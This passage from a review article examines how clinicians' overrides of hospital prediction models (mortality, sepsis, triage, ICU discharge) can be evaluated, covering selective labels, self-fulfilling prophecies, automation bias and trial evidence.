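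These results may not carry over to doctors. The law gives bail judges a narrow aim, to release most people while limiting misconduct, so researchers can evaluate them by one outcome. A doctor who dismisses a mortality alert may be thinking about the patient's comfort, the family's wishes or a shortage of beds. Still, the finding that a skilled minority can be hidden in the averages is a good reason to study each clinician's overrides separately.

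### Outcomes that treatment changes or hides

In the worked example, we assumed that we knew who would have died if nobody had acted, but hospitals only see what happened after clinicians did or didn't treat each patient.

Suppose 100 flagged patients each have a 40% risk of death without treatment, and treatment halves it. Clinicians dismiss 50 of the alerts at random and treat the other 50 patients. About 20 of the untreated patients die, compared with about 10 of the treated patients. The two groups were equally sick to begin with, but an auditor who compared their death rates would conclude that the clinicians had dismissed alerts for the sicker patients. The auditor might also conclude that the model had exaggerated the risk for the treated patients, since only 20% of them died.

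*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with a model that predicts low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Clinicians see a high risk, give fluids and hydrocortisone, and prevent the drop. The model looks less accurate the more effective the treatment is, so staff may stop using it. Treatment can also distort the data used to build a model. In a well-known case, pneumonia patients with asthma looked low-risk because they had been treated intensively.

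Sometimes the outcome is missing altogether, which researchers call the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains it with an example from lending. A lender learns whether applicants would repay only if its loan officers approve them. The lender can therefore check a program's decision to refuse someone the officers approved, but not the program's decision to approve someone they refused. Similarly, if a doctor moves a patient to intensive care, nobody finds out whether the patient would have been fine on the ward.

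D'Amour's article comments on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who worked out how much researchers can learn when some outcomes are never observed. For example, a trial could randomly give some loan officers advice from a program and leave the rest to decide alone. Because of the random assignment, both groups would see about the same share of applicants who would default. If the officers with advice approve fewer of these applicants, they must have refused more of them, even though nobody sees the refused loans default. The trial can therefore measure whether the advice improved decisions.

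A trial that compares loan officers with and without a program cannot measure exactly how the program would have done by itself, because nobody learns whether the applicants whom officers refused would have repaid. If officers overrode the program to refuse 10% of all applicants, their error rate on those decisions would depend on how many would have defaulted. With both kinds of mistake counted equally, the officers' overall error rate could be anywhere from 10 percentage points lower than the program's, if all would have defaulted, to 10 points higher, if all would have repaid. Even a good trial of doctors with and without a model may therefore not show whether the model would have done better without their overrides.

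Angelova and colleagues could get around this because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random. Lenient judges release some of the people whom strict judges would detain, so the lenient judges' cases help fill in the missing outcomes. Hospitals could try this where the rota decides which doctor sees which patient. It would work less well where senior doctors take the sickest patients, or where the recorded outcome leaves out much of what doctors are trying to achieve.

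### Predictions that make themselves come true

An override is hardest to evaluate when following the model would have caused the outcome it predicted. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A cancer centre wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and treats only patients with a good forecast. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worse forecast, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is withholding it from the patients who would benefit.

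This can look like success. In an invented example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. In the slow-growing group, 70 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast-growing group, 50 survive six months with it and 30 without it.

| | Before the model (all treated) | After the model (only the slow group treated) |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
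| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| All survivors | 120 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Model's AUROC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die, and the AUROC goes up because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. Suppose one doctor overrides the model and treats a patient with a fast-growing tumour, who survives. In an audit, that patient would count as an error by the model, while the untreated patients who died would count as correct predictions, even though nobody can tell which of them radiotherapy would have saved.

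Checking calibration would at least reveal a change, because the model predicted 50% survival for the fast group and only 30% survived. But calibration can also be misleading. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has had no effect on outcomes. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only for patients it made no difference to.

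A falling AUROC isn't always a bad sign either. If doctors used to treat no one and now treat high-risk patients, a drop means that treatment is helping. The proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and a past policy of treating everyone or no one, so hospitals can't apply them directly to a model with hundreds of inputs. But they still show that accuracy after deployment is a poor test of whether clinicians were right to follow or override a model.

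The problem can get worse when developers retrain the model. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The patient doesn't get ECMO and dies, as do others like them. Developers retrain the model on these deaths, and its prediction for such patients falls to 0%. Even if ECMO improves, the hospital will have no data showing that it now works for these patients.

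A prediction can keep doctors from learning whether it was correct even when it doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who was predicted to die and would have died anyway, the prediction was correct, but the death looks the same as one that the withdrawal caused.

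Overrides are valuable whether or not each one is right, because doctors who treat patients against a model's advice produce some of the only evidence on what treatment does for such patients. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that developers could give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and could look separately at patients who received treatment despite a poor forecast. Results from those patients are better than no evidence, but they will tend to overstate the benefit of treatment, since doctors presumably chose patients who seemed more likely to recover.

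Another remedy is to build models that predict a patient's outcome with and without a given treatment, such as the risk of death with and without ECMO. A doctor could then see whether a poor forecast meant that treatment was useless or urgent. Balcarcel and colleagues favour this approach but warn that, without trial data, it depends on strong assumptions about unrecorded differences between patients who got the treatment and those who didn't. Clinicians often override models because of such unrecorded facts, so the assumptions are weakest in the cases where reviewers of overrides most need them to hold.

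Balcarcel and colleagues also recommend trials that randomly assign whole units, hospitals or teams to work with or without a model, though these trials are expensive and the model may be out of date by the time they end. Such a trial measures the combined effect of the model and the clinicians' responses to it. To test the overrides separately, researchers would need another group of wards where staff act on every alert. The alert threshold in those wards would be set so that staff act on as many alerts as the clinicians who are free to dismiss them.

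## What have overrides done to accuracy and patient outcomes in hospitals?

None of the main hospital studies includes a group of wards where staff had to act on every alert, so researchers have had to judge overrides by weaker comparisons. The most direct comparison uses hospitalists' recorded agreement or disagreement with a mortality alert, and compares it with the simplest alternative, a higher alert threshold.

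### Agreeing with an alert or raising its threshold

Hospitalists received an alert when a deep-learning model estimated a patient's risk of dying within 30 days at 25% or more. From December 2020 to December 2024, they answered 1,830 alerts and disagreed with 15.7% of them. Saleska and colleagues later used the records to compare two rules for deciding which patients were at high risk. The first required the hospitalist to have agreed with the alert, while the second required a model score of at least 50%, regardless of the hospitalist's response.

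Neither rule worked well, with an AUROC of about 0.55 to 0.57 for each. For a yes-or-no rule, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so here the two should add up to between 1.10 and 1.14, compared with 1.00 for dismissing alerts at random. The hospitalists apparently knew a little about which flagged patients would live, but the hospitals could have learned about as much by changing one number. The task was hard for both rules because all of these patients had already scored at least 25%, and ranking people who are all very ill is much harder than telling them apart from everyone else on the ward.

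Hospitalist agreement had higher sensitivity than the 50% threshold, but lower specificity and overall accuracy. Hospitalists agreed with 84% of the alerts, while the threshold probably kept far fewer. A longer list usually contains more of the deaths, so the higher sensitivity doesn't show that hospitalists were better at recognising dying patients. A fair test would compare their agreement with a threshold that also keeps 84% of the alerts.

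Saleska and colleagues suggest that the higher sensitivity may be preferable here, because the alert only prompts a conversation about the patient's goals. That seems right, but it is also a reason not to dismiss any alerts, since acting on all 1,830 would have included every flagged patient who died. Letting hospitalists dismiss some of them can be justified only by the time it saves and the unwelcome conversations it avoids, and the study didn't measure either.

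Hospitalists disagreed with the model more often when the patient was younger or less severely ill, or had certain diagnoses, including COVID-19. Mortality models usually take age and severity into account. If this one did, a hospitalist who lowered its risk estimate because the patient was young was counting age twice. But doctors may have had good reason to distrust the model for COVID-19 patients, because the programme began in late 2020 and training data from earlier patients would have included few or no cases.

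When hospitalists agreed with the model, their patients were also much more likely to have a documented goals-of-care conversation, a referral to palliative care, or a change of code status (the instruction on whether staff should attempt resuscitation). The researchers weighted the cases to make the agree and disagree groups more alike in their recorded characteristics. But a doctor who already planned to have the conversation would also be more likely to click "agree", and weighting can't adjust for unrecorded differences like this one.

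These actions may also make the hospitalists look more accurate than they were. A patient who declines resuscitation may die sooner than she otherwise would have, and her death then counts as a correct prediction by the hospitalist who agreed with the alert. The study is retrospective and leaves out the alerts that nobody answered.

### Making a forecast with and without the model

A randomised trial avoids some of these problems. *Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024) reports the Perioperative ORACLE trial, in which 89 anaesthesiologists and nurse anaesthetists assessed 5,071 surgical patients at one centre. Working remotely for a telemedicine service, they read each patient's electronic record and estimated the patient's risk of dying within 30 days and of developing acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, within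 seven days. For a randomly chosen group of patients, they saw a machine-learning model's predictions first. According to *Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement*, the trial was meant to test whether the model would make the clinicians' estimates more accurate.

The researchers measured agreement between clinicians and the model with weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement. Its value is 0 when two raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely.

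| | Clinicians saw the model | Clinicians did not |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model on death (kappa) | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| AUROC of clinicians' forecasts of death | 0.793 | 0.780 |
| Agreement with the model on kidney injury (kappa) | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| AUROC of clinicians' forecasts of kidney injury | 0.734 | 0.688 |

Seeing the model's predictions moved clinicians' own predictions clearly closer to the model's, but the trial couldn't show that it made them more accurate. Only 98 patients died, so the estimate for deaths is very imprecise. The difference in AUROC was 0.013 (95% confidence interval −0.070 to 0.097), which is compatible with a useful gain or a real loss. Kidney injury was more common, with 450 cases, and the difference was 0.046 (−0.003 to 0.091). The paper concludes that the model did not improve clinicians' performance. For kidney injury, that conclusion is stronger than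 the data support, because most of the interval is consistent with a modest improvement.

Clinicians can come to agree with a model more without becoming more accurate if the model is only about as accurate as they are, because they exchange some of their own mistakes for some of the model's. The two sets of forecasts were also similar to begin with, presumably because both came from the same records. The trial's main weakness as evidence on overrides is that the clinicians worked remotely. They couldn't see whether a patient looked grey or struggled to finish a sentence, which is the kind of information that is supposed to make their overrides worthwhile.

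A model's advice can help more when the model is much better than the people it advises. In *Algorithm, Human, or the Centaur*, Orfanoudaki, Saghafian and colleagues asked 38 clinicians at the Mayo Clinic to predict whether organ transplant patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. The clinicians made an estimate from the patient's data, saw the model's prediction, and then estimated again. Their AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.61, but the model's was 0.89 on the same patients. On average, the clinicians moved only 36% of the way from their first estimate towards the model's. This is under-reliance, or setting aside a model's output when it is better than one's own judgment.

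The transplant specialists moved 54% of the way and their AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.88, while the endocrinologists moved 26% of the way and theirs rose only from 0.51 to 0.52. These subgroups are small, since the whole survey produced 125 forecasts for 83 patients. The clinicians also saw only a screen of data, and the survey's opening page told them how accurate the model was.

### Nurses who often disagree with a triage tool

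Taylor and colleagues (2025) studied nurses' use of an AI tool for triage, or sorting patients by urgency, across 174,648 emergency department visits. Nurses who mostly agreed with the tool outperformed it, while nurses who often disagreed did worse.

The first result is good evidence that some overrides help. A nurse who always agreed with the tool could only match its performance, so nurses who beat it must have gained their advantage in the few cases where they disagreed. The second result does not prove that disagreeing caused the errors, but a manager could easily read it that way and tell nurses to follow the tool more often.

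An invented example shows why that might achieve nothing. Nurses X and Y each sort 100 patients as urgent or not urgent. Both nurses and the tool are right for 90% of straightforward patients and 60% of complex ones, and their mistakes are independent. The only difference between the nurses is that Y works where the complex patients arrive.

| | Nurse X | Nurse Y |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward patients | 80 | 20 |
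| Complex patients | 20 | 80 |
| Share of patients on whom nurse and tool disagree | 24% | 42% |
| Nurse's accuracy | 84% | 66% |
| Tool's accuracy on the same patients | 84% | 66% |

Nurse Y disagrees with the tool nearly twice as often as Nurse X and makes about twice as many mistakes. But if Y had followed the tool every time, her accuracy would still have been 66%. Hard cases caused both the disagreements and the mistakes.

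Differences in skill can produce the same pattern. A new nurse who misjudges many patients will often disagree with an accurate tool because of those mistakes. Following the tool might well help her, but so might training, and requiring every nurse to follow it would also overrule nurses whose judgment is more accurate than the tool's. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign similar patients to different nurses, or require some nurses to accept the tool's recommendation.

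Outside hospitals, too, the number of overrides may be a poor guide to whether they improve decisions. The bail judges who outperformed their algorithm overrode it about as often as those who did worse.

### Sending patients out of intensive care

Moving a patient out of intensive care too soon risks the patient returning or dying, while waiting too long keeps a bed from someone else. *Exploring timely and safe discharge from ICU* (Wu, Shirley and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for this decision, built from 17,852 admissions to the Cleveland Clinic's medical intensive care units. Every hour, the model estimates the chance that a patient could leave intensive care and go 72 hours without dying or coming back.

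In a test on 509 admissions from April and May 2020, the model had an AUROC of 0.85. The study also compared the model's predictions with the decisions doctors made at 8:30 each morning. The study was retrospective, and the doctors apparently never saw the predictions, so their disagreements with the model are overrides only in a loose sense.

The unit of comparison is the patient-day, meaning one patient on one morning. There were 1,986.

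| | Doctors kept the patient | Doctors discharged the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted not ready | 1,590 | 120 |
| Model predicted ready | 187 | 89 |

The doctors and the model agreed on 84.5% of patient-days. The counts in the paper's text and table match only if the table's rows are the model's predictions. Reading the rows as the doctors' decisions would swap the 120 and the 187.

Other figures in the paper do conflict. Patients discharged against the model's prediction were more likely to die or return within 72 hours than patients discharged in agreement with it. The relative risk is 2.32 in the abstract, 2.23 in the results and "7 times" in the discussion. The abstract and results have the same 95% confidence interval, 1.1 to 4.9. An interval for a ratio is normally centred on the square root of the product of its ends, and √(1.1 × 4.9) is 2.32, so the 2.23 is probably an error.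 A sevenfold risk lies outside the interval. The best estimate is that the risk was roughly double, though it could be anywhere from 10% higher to nearly five times as high.

Patients discharged against the model's prediction had double the risk, but their risk was still fairly low. In the whole 2020 group, 30 patients (6.5%) died or returned within 72 hours, so most of those discharged against the prediction probably did well. Nobody knows whether another day in intensive care would have helped the others. The doctors may also have knowingly accepted a higher risk, for instance to free beds in the first months of the pandemic. The result does suggest that a warning before discharge could give doctors a reason to reassess certain patients.

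The evidence is weaker for the patients whom doctors kept, because nobody can observe what would have happened if they had left that morning. Wu and colleagues reviewed 307 charts to find out why doctors had waited. They describe all of them as cases in which the model predicted "ready" and doctors disagreed, but there were only 187 such cases, so the 307 must include the 120 disagreements in the other direction. The reviewers judged patients medically ready on 193 of the days, which is more than 187, so the paper's suggestion that most delays had no medical cause is hard to rely on.

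In the same review, human judgment was clearly useful on 25 of the days, when the disagreement came from a data error. The model's data had missed that the patient was on dialysis, drugs to support blood pressure, or a high level of oxygen, which anyone at the bedside would have seen. On another 28 days, the doctors were being cautious, for example because the patient had come off the blood pressure drugs less than 24 hours earlier. It is unknown whether that caution helped any patients.

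### Confirming or dismissing a sepsis alert

The TREWS sepsis system provides more data on how clinicians respond to live alerts than any of these studies. Clinicians at five hospitals confirmed sepsis in 38% of the roughly 28,000 alerts they evaluated.

For a rough check on the other 62%, researchers later applied a set of criteria to the hospitals' records to identify which patients had sepsis. Clinicians had confirmed 71% of the evaluated alerts on these patients, or 5,388 alerts. The other 2,200 or so were among roughly 17,600 unconfirmed alerts, so about one in eight unconfirmed alerts was for a patient with sepsis. Among confirmed alerts, the share was about half. The clinicians were therefore good at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it.

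One in eight of the unconfirmed alerts was for a patient with sepsis, so clinicians were right to leave them unconfirmed only if a missed case does less harm than seven false alarms. Many doctors would say it does more. But the count probably overstates the misses, because some patients may have developed sepsis only after the clinician answered, and a clinician can treat an infection without clicking "confirm".

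Some of the patterns look like mistakes. Among patients with sepsis who later received a substantial course of antibiotics, clinicians were more likely to dismiss the alert if the patient lacked the typical symptoms. They were also more likely to dismiss it in the evening or overnight, even after the researchers adjusted for how patients presented. The time of day gives a doctor no new information about whether a patient has sepsis, so workload is a more likely explanation for the evening and overnight dismissals than bedside knowledge.

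In a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis that Azamfirei and colleagues summarise, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for differences between patients. The relative reduction was 18.7%, which implies mortality of about 14% with prompt confirmation and 18% without. Patients with promptly confirmed alerts also got their first antibiotic order almost two hours sooner, which could plausibly explain the lower mortality.

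*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls this study a trial, but the study did not randomly assign which alerts clinicians would confirm. Doctors confirm sepsis most readily when it is obvious, and patients with an obvious infection may do better than patients whose illness is confusing. A team that responds to an alert within three hours may also have more staff that day and give better care in other ways. Statistical adjustment can account for these differences only to the extent that the records capture them.

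Even if the whole 3.3-point reduction were real, it wouldn't measure the harm of overriding, because the patients without prompt confirmation include those whose alerts clinicians dismissed, confirmed late or never opened. Ignoring an alert could affect patients very differently from rejecting it after consideration.

The design of TREWS may have made its users better at judging it. At the hospital where Henry and colleagues interviewed users, clinicians had asked for alerts they could check, so the system waited for a sign of organ damage before sending one. This sacrifices some early warning but gives the clinician something to examine, which a prediction based on a faint pattern in the data wouldn't do.

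### What clinicians know that the record lacks

Several of those users told Henry and colleagues that they saw cues at the bedside that the software had no access to. One emergency physician said, "[The system] can't help you with what it can't see." This is the usual argument for overrides. Two studies from 2026 tested part of it by looking for signs of clinicians' worry in data that warning scores normally ignore.

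In *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, Arvelo, Shipley and colleagues (2026) studied pages, the short text messages that hospital staff send to each other's pagers. They collected 1.5 million pages about 111,346 hospital stays at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They trained a model on the ten most recent pages about each patient to predict a cardiac arrest, an unplanned move to intensive care or a call to the rapid response team. They left out pages from the last three hours before the event, because a message such as "calling rapid response" would reveal the outcome.

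For predicting events within 12 hours, the pages alone had an AUROC of 0.724, compared with 0.773 for the Epic Deterioration Index, a commercial warning score computed from the patient's record. Combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.797. At the same specificity of about 98%, the combination detected 25% of events, compared with 17% for the index alone. The two scores were only moderately correlated, which suggests that the pages contain information the index does not capture.

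The gain in AUROC is small, though, and the confidence intervals overlap. Arvelo and colleagues also scored the combination only when a new page had arrived, while the index updates every 15 minutes. Staff send pages when something is happening, so some of the improvement may come from the choice of moments. In 28% of events, nobody had sent a page in the 12 hours before.

The other study, *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026), looked at how often nurses record patient observations. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient tends to check and record vital signs more often, sometimes before the values look abnormal. The study tested this on 63,285 intensive care admissions from a database covering 208 US hospitals. Patients who died or had a cardiac arrest had an average of 37.5 heart-rate entries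 over the period studied, compared with 24.7 for the others.

They compared three ways of predicting these events at least 12 hours ahead. A standard points score based on vital signs had a sensitivity of 24% and a positive predictive value of 12%. A model that used only the frequency of nurses' entries had 23% and 19%. A model that used both had 28% and 26%, so it identified slightly more of the patients than the points score did, with less than half as many false alarms for each true one. On the F-measure, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and is high only when both are high, the three scored 0.16, 0.19 and 0.25.

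Not all of this gain comes from the nurses. Wan and colleagues fitted the combined model to the hospitals' data but kept the points score's standard weights, so refitting the vital signs alone might have closed some of the gap. Nurses can also make frequent entries because of a doctor's order or a unit's rules for very sick patients, and those entries reflect instructions to watch the patient closely more than the nurse's own worry.

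The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial of a related system called CONCERN, which shows clinicians a warning score based partly on nurses' recording patterns. Wan and colleagues report that patients in units using CONCERN had a 35.6% lower risk of death and an 11.2% shorter stay than patients in units with usual care. That is a surprisingly large reduction in deaths for a warning display. The trial tested a package that included a new dashboard and staff training, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the nurses' concern.

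These studies support the claim that clinicians have information that the standard scores leave out, but they support overrides less directly. In both, a computer extracted the information and weighed it the same way for every patient, whereas a doctor who dismisses an alert must weigh it alone and in a hurry. Nurses' worry also mostly points to risk that a score has missed, while a clinician who dismisses an alert judges the risk to be lower than the score indicates. To act on a nurse's worry about a patient who never triggered an alert, a hospital needs a way for the nurse to raise the alarm directly, as many rapid response systems already allow.

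### Adding a clinician's forecast to the model's

Researchers can also test what clinicians know by recording their forecasts and checking whether adding them makes a model more accurate. Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, did this at six Mount Sinai emergency departments in New York. At the end of triage, 574 nurses recorded whether they expected each patient to be admitted, yes or no, for 46,912 visits. Because other clinicians decide who is admitted, predicting admission is a less direct test of clinical knowledge than predicting death or deterioration.

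The nurses were right 81.6% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the model, which was trained on earlier visits and used a threshold of 50%. When the researchers counted the nurse's answer as a vote alongside the model's, accuracy was 86.2%, no better than the model alone.

High accuracy is easy to achieve here because most patients were not admitted. The paper's figures imply that about 19.5% were, so predicting that nobody would be admitted would have been correct about 80.5% of the time, almost as often as the nurses were. Sensitivity, the share of admitted patients who were correctly identified, is more informative. It was 64.8% for the nurses and 70.8% for the model at a threshold of 30%, where the model also raised fewer false alarms.

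Nurses' judgment may still be useful, for two reasons. The model already used the nurse's urgency score and triage notes, so its prediction included much of her judgment before she voted. The vote also counted a nurse who was certain the same as one who was guessing. Nover and colleagues cite earlier research in which nurses did worse than a simple admission score overall but better than the score when they were confident. The earlier researchers suggested using the score by default and letting nurses overrule it only when they felt sure. The Mount Sinai study couldn't test this because its nurses didn't report how confident they were.

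In the transplant survey, adding an imitation of the clinicians' forecasts to the model raised its AUROC by 2.46%. Orfanoudaki and colleagues first fitted a simple formula that imitated the forecasts using facts such as the patient's age, weight, blood sugar and history of diabetes. They then ran the formula on all 1,537 transplant patients and gave the model its output as an extra input, instead of the clinicians' own forecasts.

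The clinicians' formula probably helped because it gave the model a ready-made weighted sum. The model works by repeatedly splitting patients into groups, which is an inefficient way to learn such a sum from a small dataset. The formula can't have added bedside knowledge, because it used only facts the model already had. The gain is evidence that doctors' general sense of what matters can help a model with little data to learn from, but it doesn't show that a doctor should overrule the model for a particular patient.

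The clinicians' disagreements with the model in that survey were not encouraging. Before they saw its prediction, they gave a higher risk than the model in 62% of forecasts for patients who were not readmitted, but in only 29% of forecasts for patients who were. A forecaster who gave every patient the same moderate risk would produce a similar pattern. After seeing the model's prediction, the clinicians still gave a higher risk in 33% of forecasts for readmitted patients, which Orfanoudaki and colleagues see as a sign that clinicians predict better than the model for some patients. They may be right, but a hospital could benefit from this only if clinicians could tell beforehand which patients these were.

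## Do clinicians notice when the model is wrong, and can better design help?

A hospital can rely on clinicians to correct a model only if they notice when it is wrong. Researchers test this by planting errors in a model's output and counting how many clinicians follow them. They can hardly do this with real patients' risk scores, so most experiments use medical images, written cases or invented treatments.

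### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, according to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*. In an error of commission, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having evidence against it. In an error of omission, a clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt. For example, a doctor using a mortality model might stop worrying about a frail patient because no alert has arrived. Override logs record only responses to alerts, so they don't include errors of omission.

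*Augmentation or erosion?* takes its clearest estimate of automation bias from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The results show that long experience gives only partial protection, but they don't measure how often radiologists follow errors in practice, because the researchers chose the error rate and put the correct suggestions first.

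Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, and a clinician can make both while always giving the model the same weight. The clinicians in the transplant survey moved, on average, 36% of the way from their own estimate towards the model's. Suppose a doctor who always does this estimates a patient's risk at 20%, and the model's estimate is 60%. Her final estimate is about 34%. If the model was right, she has under-relied on it and is 26 points too low. If the model had used a mislabelled blood result and her 20% was right, she has over-relied on it and is 14 points too high.

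In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-rays recorded a diagnosis before and after seeing an AI's verdict and a heatmap. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Students gained about as much from correct feedback (13.0 points) but lost twice as much from incorrect feedback (9.6 points). If those effects held at any error rate, students would still benefit on average from an AI that was right only 43% of the time. Improved average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that people catch the AI's mistakes.

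Clinicians' trust in a model can also change over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found ten that described clinicians relying too much on AI or favouring advice that fitted their existing beliefs. Others described clinicians dismissing alerts, or losing trust sharply after seeing an error even though the system was performing as well as expected. When a model with a positive predictive value of 25% is working normally, three of every four alerts are false, so a clinician who judges it by its last few alerts will often distrust it without good reason.

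### Physicians who had the evidence and kept the label

In the mammography experiment, nobody told the radiologists which suggestions had been wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would correct an AI if they saw each patient's outcome immediately, in two online experiments with 223 physicians in total. The task was to treat an invented disease with an unproven drug, and an AI had labelled each patient as having high or low sensitivity to the drug. Because the label predicts who will respond to treatment, this task is closer to outcome prediction than image reading is.

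Each physician saw 60 patients, 30 with each label, and decided whether to give each one the drug. The screen then showed whether the patient had recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. The labels were therefore useless, and the outcomes gave the physicians enough information to discover this.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled "lowly" sensitive | Correct answer |
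|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness (0–100) | 69.5 | 51 | 50 for both |
| Experiment 2: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness (0–100) | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

The physicians' own treatment choices made the label look correct. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, a typical physician would see about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover, compared with 14 of the other 30. The first group did better only because more of them got the drug. To discover this, a physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group, who recovered at the same rate of about 70%.

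In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still rated it fairly effective, and more effective for patients the AI had labelled as highly sensitive. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* explains this as an illusion of causality, in which people see many treated patients recover and credit the treatment. Physicians who gave the drug more often also tended to rate it higher, although the design can't prove that one caused the other.

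Some of this behaviour was reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the patients except the label, and Vinas and colleagues think they probably assumed that someone had already validated the AI. A doctor who believes that shouldn't abandon the AI after a few surprising recoveries. This reasoning applies less to the second experiment, because the instructions stated that the drug's effectiveness was unproven. The participants were also self-described doctors recruited from a survey website, and their decisions affected no real patients.

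Hospital doctors know far more about each patient than these physicians did, which should help them spot the model's errors. But they get much worse feedback, because they seldom find out how their overrides turned out.

### Why an accurate second opinion may not help

Radiologists can fail to benefit even from a model that performs better than they do. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave professional radiologists chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The August 2026 revision has 227 radiologists, up from 180 in the 2023 version (Digital Health Insights, *Does AI matter if human clinicians ignore it?*, 2023). The AI had an AUROC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. Ideally combining its predictions with the radiologists' would have raised the AUROC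 to 0.88.

Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's but didn't make them more accurate on average, because the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The AI's predictions improved the radiologists' estimates when the predicted probability of a condition was very low, and worsened them when it was intermediate. They also improved the estimates of radiologists who had been unsure, and worsened those of radiologists who had been confident that a condition was absent.

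To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula for how the radiologists updated their estimates. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

log-odds after seeing the AI = 0.26 × (evidence from the AI) + 0.88 × (log-odds before)

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely its prediction would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. A radiologist who combined this evidence perfectly with their own would give both a weight of 1. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of about a quarter, so they under-relied on it. Under-reliance alone couldn't have made their decisions worse, because someone who adjusts their judgment too little still adjusts it in the right direction.

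The radiologists' other, more harmful mistake was to treat the AI as an independent source, although it had looked at the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist puts this patient's chance at 60%, and the AI says 30%. Taken alone, 30% is evidence for the condition, because it is three times the usual rate. Under the fitted formula, she raises her estimate to about 67%. But if the AI usually gives about 60% for X-rays that look this worrying to her, 30% is surprisingly low, and she should lower her estimate.

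The same thing could happen with risk scores, because doctors and models often use the same record. In the surgical forecasting trial, clinicians who saw the model's predictions also moved towards them without a clear gain in accuracy, but this doesn't prove that they made the same mistake. The radiology experiment is also limited because it measured accuracy as agreement with the averaged opinions of five specialists.

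About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI, but a hospital that wanted to give the tool only to them would struggle to identify them. Agarwal and colleagues cite a reanalysis of their data by Yu and colleagues (2024), which found that a radiologist's accuracy without the AI did not predict how much it would help, and neither did characteristics such as years of experience, a specialism in chest imaging, or earlier use of AI tools.

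AI can falsely appear to help the weakest radiologists most. A radiologist who does badly on a set of cases without the AI, partly through bad luck, will probably do better on the same cases the second time even if the AI doesn't help. When Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of cases and the benefit from AI on another, the pattern largely disappeared. Radiologists' ability to judge their own accuracy may be a better guide to who benefits. In a 2026 study by Martin, also cited by Agarwal and colleagues, those who judged it more realistically gained more from the AI.

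These results do not necessarily conflict with the mammography experiment, where experience clearly mattered. That experiment measured how much harm wrong advice did, while Yu and colleagues measured the net effect of right and wrong advice. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* argues that junior doctors gain the most from correct alerts and lose the most from incorrect ones. If so, their net benefit could be about the same as a senior colleague's even though they are much worse at catching errors.

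### Does routine use weaken the skill to disagree?

Doctors can notice a model's mistakes only if they can judge patients without it. If using the model erodes that skill, overrides will get worse over time. The best-known evidence is again about images. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during colonoscopy. It compared procedures done without the software, from before and after its introduction.

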